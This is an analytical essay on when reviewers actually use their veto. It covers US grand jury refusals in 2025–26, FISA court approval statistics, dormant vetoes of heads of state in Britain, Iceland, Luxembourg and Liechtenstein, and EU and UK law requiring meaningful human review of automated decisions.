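Federal prosecutors gave a grand jury's refusal to indict as their reason for not prosecuting 11 suspects in 2010, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Justice Statistics, 2010* (2013). That year 87,482 people were charged with felonies in new cases, so there was one refusal for about every 8,000 people charged. ABA Journal's *Grand juries almost always indict, federal stats show* repeats a popular but misleading statistic, that grand juries refused to indict in only 11 of 162,000 federal cases. Prosecutors closed matters involving 193,021 suspects and declined to prosecute 30,670 of them, which leaves about 162,000. But magistrate judges dealt with some 69,000 of those, mostly in immigration matters, and such minor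 cases don't normally need a grand jury.

The figure of 11 is probably too low as well. It counts only suspects whose cases prosecutors dropped because a grand jury refused to indict. It leaves out refusals after which prosecutors persuaded another grand jury or brought a lesser charge. TRAC, a research group that collects federal records, has a more direct count for 1991, when grand juries refused 16 of the 25,943 matters presented to them, or about one in 1,600. From 2007 to 2016, grand juries refused to indict an average of 15 people a year, according to Pew, and the government has published no figures since.

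Prosecutors did far more of the filtering. In 2010 they dropped 7,127 suspects because the evidence was weak, about 650 for every one they dropped because a grand jury refused. Fear of the grand jury probably explains little of this, since a weak case would face a harder test at trial. Grand juries were therefore more like the lucky permit office in the earlier example than the feared one. They could approve nearly everything because prosecutors had already removed most of the bad cases.

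### The refusals of 2025 and 2026

The run of refusals began in Los Angeles after protests against immigration raids in June 2025. Prosecutors there brought at least 38 felony cases but reportedly obtained only seven indictments, according to Just Security's *Zero Evidence*. In August the Trump administration sent federal agents and troops into Washington. The Associated Press's *More rebukes for prosecutors* (2025) reported that grand juries in the city had refused to indict at least seven times in five cases by September 2. At the old national average of 15 refusals a year across more than 90 federal districts, a typical district would have seen one about every six years.

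Grand juries also refused to indict in several political cases. In December 2025, two in Virginia declined to indict New York Attorney General Letitia James, who had sued President Trump. In February 2026, one in Washington refused to indict six Democratic members of Congress over a video telling military personnel they could refuse illegal orders. On October 27, another refused to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide, over her 2022 testimony to Congress about the Capitol riot. Three days later, Washington grand jurors refused to indict someone accused of voting in two places in 2024, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment* (2026), which cites The New York Times.

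Just Security had counted at least 18 publicly known refusals to indict by the summer of 2026. That total alone doesn't prove that refusals have become more common nationally, because it is close to the old yearly average and below the 23 that Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports for 2007. But the older figures come from official nationwide records, while the new count includes only refusals that became public despite the secrecy of the proceedings, and it treats the reportedly repeated refusals in Los Angeles as only two. The clearest sign of change is that so many refusals happened in a few places within weeks.

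A refusal often failed to end the case, because prosecutors had other ways to proceed.

| Case | Known refusals | What prosecutors did next |
|---|---|---|
| Sidney Reid, accused of assault while filming an immigration arrest in Washington | 3 | Charged a misdemeanour, a lesser crime that needs no grand jury; a trial jury acquitted her |
| Sean Dunn, accused of throwing a sandwich at a federal agent in Washington | 1 | Charged a misdemeanour; a trial jury acquitted him |
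| Kevontae Stewart, accused of illegally carrying a gun in Washington | 1 | Obtained an indictment from a local grand jury, which a federal judge allowed |
| The "Broadview Six", protesters at an immigration facility near Chicago | 1 | Won an indictment at the third presentation, then dropped all charges |
| Letitia James | 2 | Appealed to revive an earlier indictment, which a judge had dismissed because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful |

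Prosecutors who can try again after a grand jury refuses to indict have the same advantage as a company that can apply to several ethics boards. The Broadview case also shows how much a prosecutor can influence the jurors. After the first grand jury refused and the second presentation was cut short, the prosecutor vouched personally for the case, excused a juror who disagreed, and talked to jurors outside the grand jury room. This became known because Judge April Perry ordered full transcripts, an unusual step. In *United States Attorney Andrew S. Boutros Announces Sweeping Reforms*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois has since announced new procedures, which it calls the most substantial in decades. Federal courts in Washington and northern Illinois now require prosecutors to tell a judge whenever a grand jury refuses to indict, so they can no longer hide a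 failed first attempt by making a second.

### Why the jurors began to refuse

Jurors may have known more than before, trusted prosecutors less, or received weaker cases. Grand juries give no reasons, so the evidence for each explanation is indirect.

The rules about what jurors hear did not change, but jurors in Washington and Los Angeles lived where the events took place and may have known about them from the news or their own experience. Some accusations were also easy to judge without expert knowledge, such as the claim that throwing a sandwich is a serious assault.

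There is better evidence that the cases changed. Two of the people whom Washington grand juries refused to indict in 2025 had allegedly threatened to kill President Trump. Police had described one person accused of threatening him as drunk and intellectually disabled, according to Lawfare. Prosecutors would once have dropped many such cases. In 2010, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, they declined to pursue 89% of the 339 suspects investigated for threatening the president and took only 8% to a district court. In the James case, career prosecutors had reportedly found too little evidence before a newly installed chief prosecutor took over and won the first indictment.

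Lack of experience may have contributed. Marnin (2025), in *‘Extremely unusual.’ Grand jurors refuse to indict several in DC*, quotes one observer who suggests that this can happen when an office loses its most seasoned prosecutors. Reason puts more weight on politically motivated charges based on inadequate evidence. In either case, the screening of cases before they reached the grand jury had weakened.

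Judges have said openly that they trust prosecutors less. American courts normally presume that government lawyers act honestly. *Grand Juries in DC Reject Wave of Charges Under Trump's Crackdown*, a New York Times report reprinted by Reader Supported News, describes how this presumption began to erode in criminal cases. Barbara McQuade, a former chief federal prosecutor in Michigan, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that in 20 years at the Justice Department she had never heard of a judge examining grand jury transcripts over suspected misconduct. After reading the Broadview transcripts, Judge Perry said her trust in government lawyers "has been broken".

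Jurors may have reacted in the same way, which would have been reasonable. Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui found that over eight weeks in 2025, Washington's federal prosecutors had moved to dismiss 21% of the cases they had started with a criminal complaint, compared with 0.5% over the previous ten years. As a rough guide, suppose those figures were the share of bad cases, and a juror judges 90% of both good and bad cases correctly. When 0.5% of cases are bad, only about 4% of her objections are correct, so she does well to defer. When 21% are bad, about 71% of her objections are correct, so it makes sense for her to refuse even though her ability hasn't changed.

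This helps explain how a veto can come back within weeks. Reviewers only have to notice that the proposer has become less reliable; they don't need training or new powers. Grand jurors are well placed to notice because the same group may hear many cases from one office over several months, and a few bad cases could make them more sceptical of the next.

Weaker cases therefore seem to be the main cause of the refusals, and they probably also lowered jurors' trust, which made further refusals easier. The new court records could help test this. If jurors had simply received worse cases, refusals should rise only for the doubtful ones, but if they had stopped trusting the office, refusals should also rise for ordinary drug and gun charges. Stewart's gun case is slight evidence of lost trust, but it is only one case.

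### A secret court with two sets of figures

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to review requests to wiretap or search suspected spies, terrorists and other agents of foreign powers. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, describes how the court works. The Chief Justice picks its 11 judges from among federal judges. To approve a request, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses or is about to use the phone line, account or property in question. The judge bases this finding on a statement of facts in the government's application.

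The target takes no part and rarely finds out. A defence lawyer may later expose a bad warrant at a criminal trial, but in 2025 the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it meant to use certain information from this kind of surveillance.

EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, compiled by an American privacy group, lists about 15,000 applications from 1979 to 2002 and no outright rejections. In 2002 the court required changes to two applications, but the government appealed and a higher court ordered the judges to approve them as submitted.

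These older figures leave out much of the court's work. The government has to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. If the court raises concerns, the government can abandon the proposal or revise it before filing a final version. The Justice Department counts only final versions, so a proposal that the government abandons never appears as a denial. Since 2016, the government's annual letters have also included a count by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts that covers both proposals and final versions.

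The share of applications that the surveillance court changes or refuses depends heavily on whether final or proposed applications are counted. For 2017, the Justice Department reported that the court modified 154 of 1,349 final applications for surveillance or searches and denied none, according to FPRI's *The 2017 FISA Reporting Season Has Ended* (2018). The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, whose total also included other kinds of request, reported 391 applications modified, 50 denied in part and 26 denied in full. The Department of Justice (2026) gives both counts for 2025. The court modified eight of 254 final applications, or 3%. Of 257 proposed applications, it modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, a total of 39%.

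| Year | Who counted | Applications | Modified | Denied in whole or part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Justice Department | 1,588 | 2% | 0% |
| 2015 | Justice Department | 1,457 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 2016 | Courts | 1,485 | 21% | 2% |
| 2018 | Courts | 1,142 | 21% | 6% |
| 2019 | Courts | 863 | 26% | 6% |
| 2020 | Courts | 489 | 25% | 7% |
| 2021 | Courts | 391 | 25% | 6% |
| 2025 | Courts | 257 | 32% | 7% |

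The jump between 2015 and 2016 probably comes much more from the new method than from stricter judges. In 2013 Judge Reggie Walton, who led the court, told Congress that its review had led to substantive changes in more than 24% of applications. The official figure for that year was 2%.

Modifications vary in importance. The court may shorten the surveillance, correct the description of the target, tighten the rules for handling what agents collect, or merely require another report. The courts' count of modifications misses some of the court's influence because it leaves out cases where judges' questions led the government to add facts to an application without changing the proposed order. The count also can't show how much the listed changes protected anyone. Ethics boards have the same problem with their many corrections to consent forms.

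### Errors the judges could not see

The figures at least suggest that the judges read the applications and raised objections, but they could not object to facts that the FBI had left out.

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported on four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four, but Horowitz found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. The FBI had left out information that weakened its case, and one of its lawyers had altered an email to say Page had not been a source for another government agency.

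In March 2020 Horowitz published early results from a review of 29 other applications. The FBI is supposed to keep a file of documents supporting each factual claim it makes to the court, but it could not find the file for four of the applications. Horowitz's staff found apparent errors or unsupported claims in all of the other 25, averaging about 20 per application. The Justice Department later judged that only a few of the errors mattered to the case for surveillance. But the judges had been relying on a checking procedure that often failed, and they could not have learned this from the applications.

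The court's presiding judge, Rosemary Collyer, responded to the first report by questioning whether the FBI's other applications were reliable. Denials did not then rise sharply, which suggests that lost trust is not enough to revive a veto. The court denied 6% of applications in whole or in part in 2019, 7% in 2020 and 6% in 2021.

A 57% fall in applications between 2018 and 2020 weakens this comparison. The FBI may have stopped submitting its weaker cases, so judges could have become stricter and still denied the same share. The pandemic or a change in priorities might also explain the fall, which had begun before the first report. Even so, a judge who distrusts the FBI in general can't tell which application contains a false statement, and denying more applications on suspicion alone would block many sound ones.

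Grand jurors have the same difficulty when the evidence doesn't reveal the fault. Jurors who refuse a flimsy assault charge may still approve a false one if the witness is convincing. In Minnesota, a case against two men accused of assaulting an immigration officer collapsed after prosecutors disclosed new evidence that contradicted the charges. The government suspended two agents while it investigated whether they had lied to the grand jury. In Wyoming, three judges threw out nine indictments because the chief federal prosecutor had called defendants "murderers" in front of the grand jurors.

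### Outside advisers and the limits of disclosure

Congress had already tried to give the surveillance judges another source of advice. A 2015 law created a panel of outside experts, called *amici curiae* ("friends of the court"), who can argue for privacy or explain technology. The court must appoint at least one when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. It may appoint one in any other case.

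The court seldom uses these advisers for ordinary applications. In 2024 it received 352 applications, not counting some whose number is secret, and the court and its appeal court made seven appointments between them. An adviser appointed because of a legal question is also unlikely to discover that an FBI agent left something out. An application like those for Page, in which the main faults were factual, would not automatically require an adviser.

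A law passed in April 2024 extended the advisers' role by requiring the court to appoint one when reviewing the general rules for surveillance under Section 702, which let agencies target foreigners abroad without an order for each person. The court could decline if an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The requirement applied only to reviews under Section 702, which expired on June 12, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

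Other parts of the 2024 law deal more directly with the errors Horowitz found. Every application must now include a certification that it is accurate and complete, and any information the applicant knows that might count against the government's case. When the government asks to extend surveillance of an American, the judge who heard the original request must generally hear the new one, so that someone who remembers the original claims can compare them with the results. Employees who deliberately mislead the court face dismissal or suspension without pay.

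These rules give officials stronger reasons to be honest, but the judge still learns about contrary evidence mainly from the agency that wants the surveillance. Horowitz's staff found the errors because they could open the FBI's files. The court could get some of this protection if independent auditors checked a random sample of applications against those files each year and reported the results to the judges. The audits would come too late for some targets, but the judges would learn how much to trust later applications.

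## Heads of state whose veto lay unused

Monarchs and presidents lost most of their power over legislation because elected parliaments gained a better claim to decide, not because parliaments knew more. Their vetoes are therefore poor evidence about how a better-informed proposer affects a reviewer, but better evidence about whether a power can come back after long disuse, as the grand jury's did, and what happens to it then. In Britain the veto survives only as a formality. A president of Iceland revived his veto, Luxembourg abolished its Grand Duke's after he tried to use it, and voters in Liechtenstein chose to keep their prince's.

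### British royal assent

A bill passed by the British Parliament becomes law only when the monarch approves it, a step known as *royal assent*. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse. In March 1708 she rejected a bill to organise a militia in Scotland, because a French invasion fleet was on its way there and her ministers feared that the militia would be disloyal. Evans (2020), in *Braking the law*, doubts that she was defying Parliament even then.

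Parliament has never repealed the monarch's power to refuse a bill, and a bill refused today would not become law, according to the blog Head of Legal. The monarch is kept from refusing by a *constitutional convention*, a rule that politicians and officials treat as binding although no court will enforce it. An act can be lawful and still breach a convention. In 1981, Canada's Supreme Court ruled that the federal government could lawfully have the constitution amended without the provinces' consent, but that doing so would breach convention if the amendment affected their powers, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Patriation Reference*.

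The British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings proposed a widely used test for a convention. There must be precedents, the people involved must believe a rule binds them, and there must be a good reason for the rule. Royal assent easily passes this test. Monarchs have approved every bill for three centuries, everyone concerned regards this as a duty, and the reason is that an unelected person should not overrule an elected parliament.

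Each approval also strengthens the expectation of assent, so people would see a refusal as an attack on Parliament, however bad the bill was. Refusing could damage the monarchy even if the monarch is right about the bill, so she approves it and adds another precedent. Walter Bagehot wrote in 1867 that the Queen "must sign her own death warrant" if both houses sent it to her. Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions applies in reverse here, because the reviewer adjusts her conduct to the response she expects from the proposer.

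People have occasionally asked a monarch to break the convention of assenting to bills. In 1914 George V came close to refusing the bill that gave Ireland its own parliament, but ministers talked him out of it (Craig 2019, *Could the Government Advise the Queen to Refuse Royal Assent*). During that dispute Arthur Balfour, a former Conservative prime minister, argued that a power meant for rare use "cannot become obsolete merely because it is rarely used".

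In 1972 a member of the public argued that the Queen should reject the bill that took Britain into what became the European Union. The University of Sydney's *Constitutional monarchy and royal assent for government bills* (2019) describes the government's first draft of a reply. The draft said that she could not refuse a bill that both houses had passed and ministers advised her to approve. The Lord Chancellor's Office then pointed out that ministers give no advice on royal assent. The correction matters because the draft had implied that the Queen might refuse a bill if ministers advised her to.

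In 2019, when Parliament was preparing to pass a Brexit law against the government's wishes, lawyers argued over whether ministers could properly advise the Queen to refuse assent. *Precedent for Delaying Royal Assent* (Crampin, 2019) lists John Finnis and Robert Craig among those who thought they could, and Mark Elliott, Jeff King and Tom Poole among those who disagreed. The case for refusal rested on the convention that the monarch follows ministers' advice. Elliott replied in Public Law for Everyone's *Can the Government veto legislation by advising the Queen* (2019) that this would let the government block any law it disliked. In his view, the Queen's duty to approve bills left ministers with nothing to advise her about.

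The bill received royal assent on April 8, 2019. Tierney and Young (2019) then closed the discussion on their constitutional law blog with *Editors' note*, because events had overtaken it. Parliament passed a second such law later that year, which the Queen also approved. Evans concludes that the royal veto is a dead letter. He is probably right, but 2019 was a weak test because ministers are not known to have advised a refusal. Elliott left open whether truly exceptional circumstances might justify one.

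Ministers have a much more useful veto at an earlier stage. A bill that would create significant new spending needs a financial resolution before the House of Commons can examine it in detail, and only a minister can propose one. Evans reports that in the 2017–19 session MPs voted 229 to 44 for a bill to cancel a planned cut in the number of MPs, but the bill stalled because the government never proposed the resolution. A bill for a referendum on EU membership had stalled in the same way in 2014, after a vote of 283 to none. Neither bill got as far as royal assent, so a count of refusals would not include them.

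### How Iceland's president revived a power

Since Iceland became a republic in 1944, its president has been asked to confirm each law. If the president refuses, Article 26 of the constitution lets the law take effect anyway but requires a referendum as soon as possible on whether to keep it.

No Icelandic president used the power to refuse a law for sixty years. According to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Referendum on the Icesave agreement law* (2010), Vigdís Finnbogadóttir, president from 1980 to 1996, said several times that she would never refuse a law merely because she disagreed with it, since doing so would divide the country.

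Her successor, Ólafur Ragnar Grímsson, used the power for the first time on June 2, 2004, when he refused a law on media ownership. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Presidential election in Iceland 26th June 2004* (2004) reports that some critics thought the law was meant to keep one businessman out of the media. The businessman's group already controlled a television channel, several radio stations and two newspapers. The president said in his statement that parliament and the public were too far apart on an important matter. He said he was not criticising parliament or taking a position on the law, and that the nation "has the final word". Parliament withdrew the law to avoid a referendum.

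Later that month he won re-election with 86% of the valid votes. The result is weak evidence of what voters thought of his refusal, because his main rival was almost unknown.

The next dispute concerned Icesave, an online savings business that had many British and Dutch customers and failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Britain and the Netherlands compensated those customers and wanted Iceland to repay the money. In December 2009, Iceland's parliament voted to guarantee €3.8 billion in loans for this purpose, nearly €12,000 for every person in the country. The vote was 33 to 30, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Referendum on the law on the Icesave Agreement in Iceland* (2010).

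About a quarter of Iceland's voters signed a petition against the law, and on January 5, 2010, the president refused to sign the law. He argued in his declaration that a lasting solution required the whole nation to take part in the decision (President of Iceland, 2010). The government had wanted the law but did not challenge his right to refuse it. In the Government of Iceland's *National referendum to take place as soon as possible* (2010), the prime minister stressed the need to respect the constitution and said that all parties agreed to hold the referendum.

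Voters rejected the guarantee on March 6, with 98.1% of valid votes against it on a turnout of 63%. The margin exaggerates the disagreement between parliament and the public, because Britain and the Netherlands had by then offered better terms and few people had reason to vote for the old ones.

The three governments negotiated a new agreement, and in February 2011 parliament approved it by a much larger majority. The president again refused to sign it. The President of Iceland (2011) reasoned that parliament and the people had already shared the power to make law on this matter, and that no general election had since given parliament a new mandate. On April 9 voters rejected the agreement by 59.8% to 40.2%, on 75% turnout. This vote is better evidence of real disagreement, because these were the latest terms and parliament had backed them strongly.

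In January 2013 the EFTA Court, which hears cases about Iceland's obligations under European market rules, ruled in Iceland's favour. The president had only needed to judge that voters might disagree with parliament, and in 2010 he had a very large petition as evidence. He had not needed to foresee the ruling or to understand bank guarantees better than parliament did. A reviewer who knows less than the proposer can therefore still use a veto well if a refusal passes the decision to someone else with a good claim to make it.

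The president's veto has since become an accepted part of Iceland's government. In 2012 the president won another term with 53% of the vote, against 33% for a rival who wanted a more ceremonial presidency. Parliament needed a special bill to organise the 2010 referendum, but the Elections Act now requires a referendum within two months of the president refusing to sign a bill.

### How Luxembourg's Grand Duke lost his

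Luxembourg's constitution used to require the Grand Duke to approve each law as well as proclaim it. In December 2008 Grand Duke Henri said that, for reasons of conscience, he would not approve a law allowing doctors to end the lives of terminally ill patients who repeatedly asked for this in writing.

Parliament changed the constitution on March 12, 2009, so that Grand Duke Henri only proclaimed laws and no longer approved them. The euthanasia law came into force five days later.

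The change was less hostile than it sounds, because the Grand Duke accepted it. Until it took effect, amendments also needed his approval, so he could have blocked this one. He reigned until he abdicated in 2025. The amendment let parliament pass its law without making him approve something he thought was wrong. But it also removed his veto over every future law, including any he might have opposed with public support.

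### Why Liechtenstein's voters kept the veto

Liechtenstein, which had about 19,000 registered voters in 2012, has a monarch with real political power. In March 2003, 64% of voters backed a plan by Prince Hans-Adam II to extend his powers, including his veto. On the same day, 83% rejected a rival plan that would have reduced his powers.

Before a 2011 referendum on allowing abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy, his son Alois, who exercises those powers as regent, said he would block the change even if voters approved it. They narrowly rejected it, so he never had to use the veto. His threat may have affected the result, since some supporters may have decided that voting for the change was pointless.

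Opponents of the veto then collected 1,726 valid signatures, 226 more than they needed, to force a referendum on whether to stop the prince from vetoing referendum results. On July 1, 2012, 76.4% voted against the proposal. Turnout was 83%, and about 61% of all registered voters voted to keep the veto.

Some voters may have cared more about the royal family than about the veto. Hans-Adam had threatened to leave the country if he lost the 2003 vote, so they could reasonably have worried about what his family would do after a defeat in 2012. Since 2003, the constitution has also allowed voters, as a last resort, to abolish the monarchy without the prince's consent.

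### What decided whether each veto survived

The main differences among the four countries are as follows.

| | Effect of a refusal | Public backing | How to remove the power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The bill fails | Untested | An Act of Parliament, with royal assent | Unused since 1708 |
| Iceland | Voters decide | Voters rejected both laws referred to them | Votes by two parliaments, with an election in between | Used three times and kept |
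| Luxembourg | The law fails | No referendum | Two votes in parliament, with the Grand Duke's approval | Removed in 2009 |
| Liechtenstein | The law fails, even if voters approved it | 76% voted against limiting the veto | A constitutional amendment, with the prince's approval | Kept |

The Icelandic president's power was much easier to defend because a refusal passed the question to voters. A politician who attacked the refusal would have seemed to be denying them a say. Henri's refusal would have left the final decision with him, so parliament could present its amendment as a defence of democracy.

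Liechtenstein shows that a veto can survive without this advantage if the public supports its holder. Public backing probably mattered more than the effect of a refusal, since Iceland's president would have been much weaker if voters had approved the Icesave laws by large margins. Luxembourg held no referendum on the veto, so its removal shows only that parliament was determined and the Grand Duke was willing to give way.

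How hard a veto was to remove mattered mostly once someone had a reason to remove it. Luxembourg's parliament could act within about three months, while Iceland's would have had to wait for an election in which voters could defend the president. Disuse can protect a veto by giving nobody a reason to repeal it. Britain's Parliament could have abolished royal assent at almost any time but has not, because a monarch who never refuses assent obstructs nobody's plans.

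A head of state who expects to lose a dormant veto by using it should save it for a law so harmful that stopping it is worth the loss. Even then the veto might not work, as Henri lost his before he could stop anything. Each bad law she lets through also strengthens the expectation that she will approve the next one. Iceland's president found that occasionally refusing a law and sending it to the voters avoids much of this difficulty.

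Four countries are too few to establish a general rule, and they differ in many other ways. Iceland's president was elected, for instance, while the other three heads of state inherited their positions.

### Whether disuse can end a power

Constitutional scholars disagree about whether a written power can lapse because nobody uses it. Richard Albert of the University of Texas argues that it can, and in *Los métodos de la reforma informal* (2019) he calls this *constitutional desuetude*. It occurs when politicians knowingly leave a constitutional rule unused for a long time and publicly reject it, until their successors no longer treat it as binding. The rule remains in the text of the constitution, but an unwritten rule now forbids using it.

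Long disuse alone does not amount to desuetude under this definition. Albert distinguishes desuetude from dormancy, and his example of dormancy is the Australian governor-general's rarely needed power to dismiss a government. He also restricts desuetude to countries with a written constitution, so British royal assent falls outside his definition, although the unwritten rule against refusing it works in much the same way.

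Albert's main example is the Canadian federal government's power to annul a provincial law within a year of receiving it. The Supreme Court unanimously confirmed in 1938 that this power of disallowance was valid. The government has used it 112 times, most recently in 1943, against an Alberta law that stopped enemy aliens and members of the Hutterites, a pacifist religious community, from leasing land. Since then, Albert argues, Canadians have come to see the provinces as equal partners of the federal government, so using the power would do the government serious political damage. Where the government might once have annulled a law, it now asks the Supreme Court for an opinion on it.

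Charlotte Dalwood (2024) replies in *Original Powers* that "a constitutional provision never dies", because people can always appeal to neglected parts of a constitution to criticise what politicians are doing. If disuse could cancel those parts, politicians could weaken a constitution by ignoring it. Dalwood wants the federal government to annul provincial laws that restrict the rights of transgender people.

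She also disputes that politicians ever rejected the power. At a 1971 conference, Pierre Trudeau's federal government offered to give it up if the provinces accepted a charter of rights. Ten years later the provinces insisted on the notwithstanding clause, which lets a legislature override some of those rights, and Trudeau withdrew the offer. Both sides therefore left the power in the constitution knowing they could have removed it.

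This history is a serious problem for Albert's example, since he treats public rejection as essential. But it doesn't show that a government could now use the power successfully. Trudeau may have kept it as a bargaining chip or a last resort, and no government used it in the next four decades.

Dalwood and Albert disagree partly about what it means for a power to end. Dalwood can be right that disallowance remains lawful while Albert is right that politicians treat it as unusable. A government that used disallowance would find out whether the provinces, the courts and the public accepted the result, much as Iceland's president did in 2004.

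Canada's notwithstanding clause shows that a power can seem dead and still be used later. In 1981 Jean Chrétien, then justice minister, told parliament that legislatures were unlikely to use it except on uncontroversial matters. Albert (2018) titled a chapter "The Desuetude of the Notwithstanding Clause", with the subtitle "and How to Revive It". In 2023 Saskatchewan used the clause to protect a highly controversial law requiring parental consent before pupils under 16 could change the names or pronouns they used at school.

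Iceland's power would also have been hard to classify in 2003. Politicians had knowingly left it unused for nearly sixty years, and a former president had said publicly that disagreeing with a law was not enough reason for her to use it. But she had not denied that the power existed, so under Albert's definition it was probably dormant. That is much easier to see now that a president has used it.

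An unused power may also be easier to revive if no other institution does its job, which may help explain why Iceland's came back and Canada's has not. In Canada, the Supreme Court took over much of the work that disallowance had done. In Iceland, nothing had replaced the president's power to refer a law to voters, and the country had held no national referendum since 1944.

A country can avoid the uncertainty by changing the text, as Luxembourg did. Evans would like Britain's Parliament to declare that royal assent is not a choice, so that people need not repeat the argument whenever a government dislikes a law. Conventions can also be forgotten. In Double Aspect's *Forget Me Not* (2026), the legal scholar Leonid Sirota warns that some of Canada's are in danger of this, which would change the constitution without anyone deciding to. If politicians forgot a convention against using a veto,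 the power would remain in the text, and its next holder might use it without realising that a rule had ever forbidden it.

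## Laws that require human review to be real

The British public knows that the monarch will approve a bill, so royal assent doesn't mislead them. But someone refused a loan or an insurance claim usually can't tell whether the employee who signed the refusal studied the case or just passed on a computer's answer. European and American lawmakers have tried to guarantee a real human review of such decisions. Some of their rules, however, apply only when a machine decides alone, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little.

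### How a signature can avoid the rule

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the result.

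These protections depend on the word "solely", which has long worried lawyers, according to *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters. Suppose a bank's software rejects 10,000 loan applications and a clerk spends five seconds approving each rejection, about 14 hours in total. If those clicks counted as human decisions, Article 22 would not apply, and applicants would lose the right to demand a human review.

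### A credit score that was already a decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in December 2023, in *Case C‑634/21*. A woman in Germany had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the underlying data. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said that lenders made the decisions. Lenders generally don't have those details, so they couldn't have explained the score either.

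The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could get around Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another issue the refusal. SCHUFA's scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions covers it, even if someone at the bank signs every refusal.

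The judges considered who had real authority over the decision, not just who had formal authority. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result depends on the factual finding about how often a low score led to refusal, and the court gave no figure for how often is enough. A high refusal rate for low scorers is also ambiguous, like the Spanish police's high rate of agreement with their software. A bank could lower the rate by telling staff to approve a few low scorers at random.

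### The drivers whom Uber removed

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether employees who reviewed a computer's findings had really taken part in the decision. It ruled in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, describes the case about closed accounts. Uber had permanently removed four drivers for alleged fraud. Its software searched for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required these employees to examine other facts as well.

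The appeal court found that three of the four removals were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers. The fourth driver had been interviewed before his removal, which made real human involvement plausible. A lower court had accepted Uber's account of its reviews, but the appeal judges found the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers. One of its members advised the drivers' lawyer.

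European data-protection authorities had already set out a similar test in their guidelines. As Metikoš (2023) summarises it in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings, someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must be involved in more than a symbolic way.

The most useful part of the Amsterdam ruling is that Uber had to show what its reviewers had done. A driver cannot know how long an employee spent on the file, but the company can produce logs, notes and correspondence. An interview is still imperfect evidence, because it shows that someone listened to the driver but not that anything the driver said could have changed the result.

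The court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation of an algorithm covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš also points out that if a person formally decides but an algorithm plays a crucial part, the people affected may learn nothing about how it works. Austria's regulator took a broader view in 2020 and granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated.

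In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority gave Uber a much larger fine, €824,990,000, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French regulator, CNIL. The Dutch authority found that Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently removed some for low ratings, without any human involvement. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber will appeal. The company denies that it ever automated permanent removals, and says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

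A regulator can more easily prove that no human was involved than that a human reviewed cases carelessly. Companies may respond to the fine by hiring reviewers, but whether those reviewers actually scrutinize decisions will depend on regulators and courts asking the questions the Amsterdam judges asked.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that they would move Article 22 away from a ban with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their common position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*),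 so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

### Britain permits more automation

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether there was meaningful involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

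The *Guidance on AI and data protection* from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, predates the new articles and describes meaningful involvement. Reviewers must not apply the system's recommendation as a matter of routine. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should weigh it against all available data and other relevant factors.

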